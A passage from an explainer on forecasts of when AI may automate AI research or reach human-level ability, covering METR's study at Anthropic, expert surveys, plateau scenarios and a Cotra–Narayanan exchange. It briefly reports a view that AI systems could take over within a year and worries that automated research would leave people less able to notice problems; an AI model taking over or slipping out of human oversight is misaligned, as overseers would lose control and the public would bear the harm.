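According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause. Mowshowitz is more cautious, putting the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless someone had tried to slow development. He thinks some forecasters are overreacting to METR's report after ignoring months of similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. Eli Lifland's median, for example, moved from about 2030 to 2027, and it could move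 back as quickly if the next few models are weaker than expected.

Naam remains unconvinced, because AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the forecasts imply. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published figures of the same quality. METR studied only Anthropic, so its finding doesn't directly contradict his. Comparable measurements at all three companies would show whether Anthropic is unusual or the real-work figures leave out much of what AI contributes.

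### Dates for human-level AI

Broader surveys give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). In a July 2026 list of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Both sets of forecasts predate METR's report.

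The definitions explain some of the difference. The institute requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI had a 95% chance of meeting that standard by some year in each of 20 occupations, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 36% chance of meeting it in all 20. The chances in real occupations are correlated, which makes the combined chance higher, but under such a demanding definition the date still depends on the slowest occupation.

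Forecasts of "human-level AI" are harder to interpret if AI levels off at different points in different occupations. Falling short of the best people in just one occupation could delay "human-level AI" for decades, even after AI had taken over AI research, biology and most office work. A forecaster could therefore expect automated AI research in 2027 but not AGI until 2050, because AI might still be unable to do other jobs, such as running a hospital.

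### What an early or late plateau would mean

Much would still change after an early plateau, because companies have only begun to use existing models. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity effort, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software. People now find such weaknesses faster than they can fix them. If models stopped improving, people could catch up on the fixes before AI found a new class of weakness.

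Anthropic thinks a plateau would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. It would also provide much of what supporters of a pause want without requiring companies in different countries to prove that they had stopped training. Proving this would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. But a plateau, like a badly organised pause, could let careless developers catch up with careful ones, and dangerous abilities that only a few companies had at the start could become common.

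If AI progress levels off late, AI may reach dangerous levels of ability long before it stops improving, so the eventual plateau would offer no protection. Toner and colleagues worry that as AI did more of the research, people would understand less of it and have less time to notice problems. Much of the acceleration could also happen inside companies, with few outward signs until the resulting systems were in use.

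The time governments would have between the automation of AI research and large effects elsewhere would depend partly on how well research ability carries over to other work. They would have some warning if AI needed a lot of new data, or a long period of trial and error, for each new field, but might have almost none if it learned new fields quickly.

In Cotra and Narayanan's conversation, Narayanan expects the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra asks him to imagine a trial showing that AI can guide random high-school students through making smallpox. He hopes that earlier tests would reveal the danger while it was still growing, and would rather tighten controls on the necessary materials than stop AI development. But he accepts that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence were strong enough and the pause would keep the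 ability from attackers.

Cotra also asks what he would think if outsiders could see AI companies rapidly letting their systems make decisions across broad areas of the business, including how to spend significant sums. He replies that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. METR has come closer than any other outsider to checking for this. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and found that people were still running the research.

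Because of this uncertainty, Mowshowitz concludes that a plan for dealing with advanced AI is a bad one if it needs several more years to work, or if it has no fallback in case AI hasn't taken over its own research by the end of 2027.
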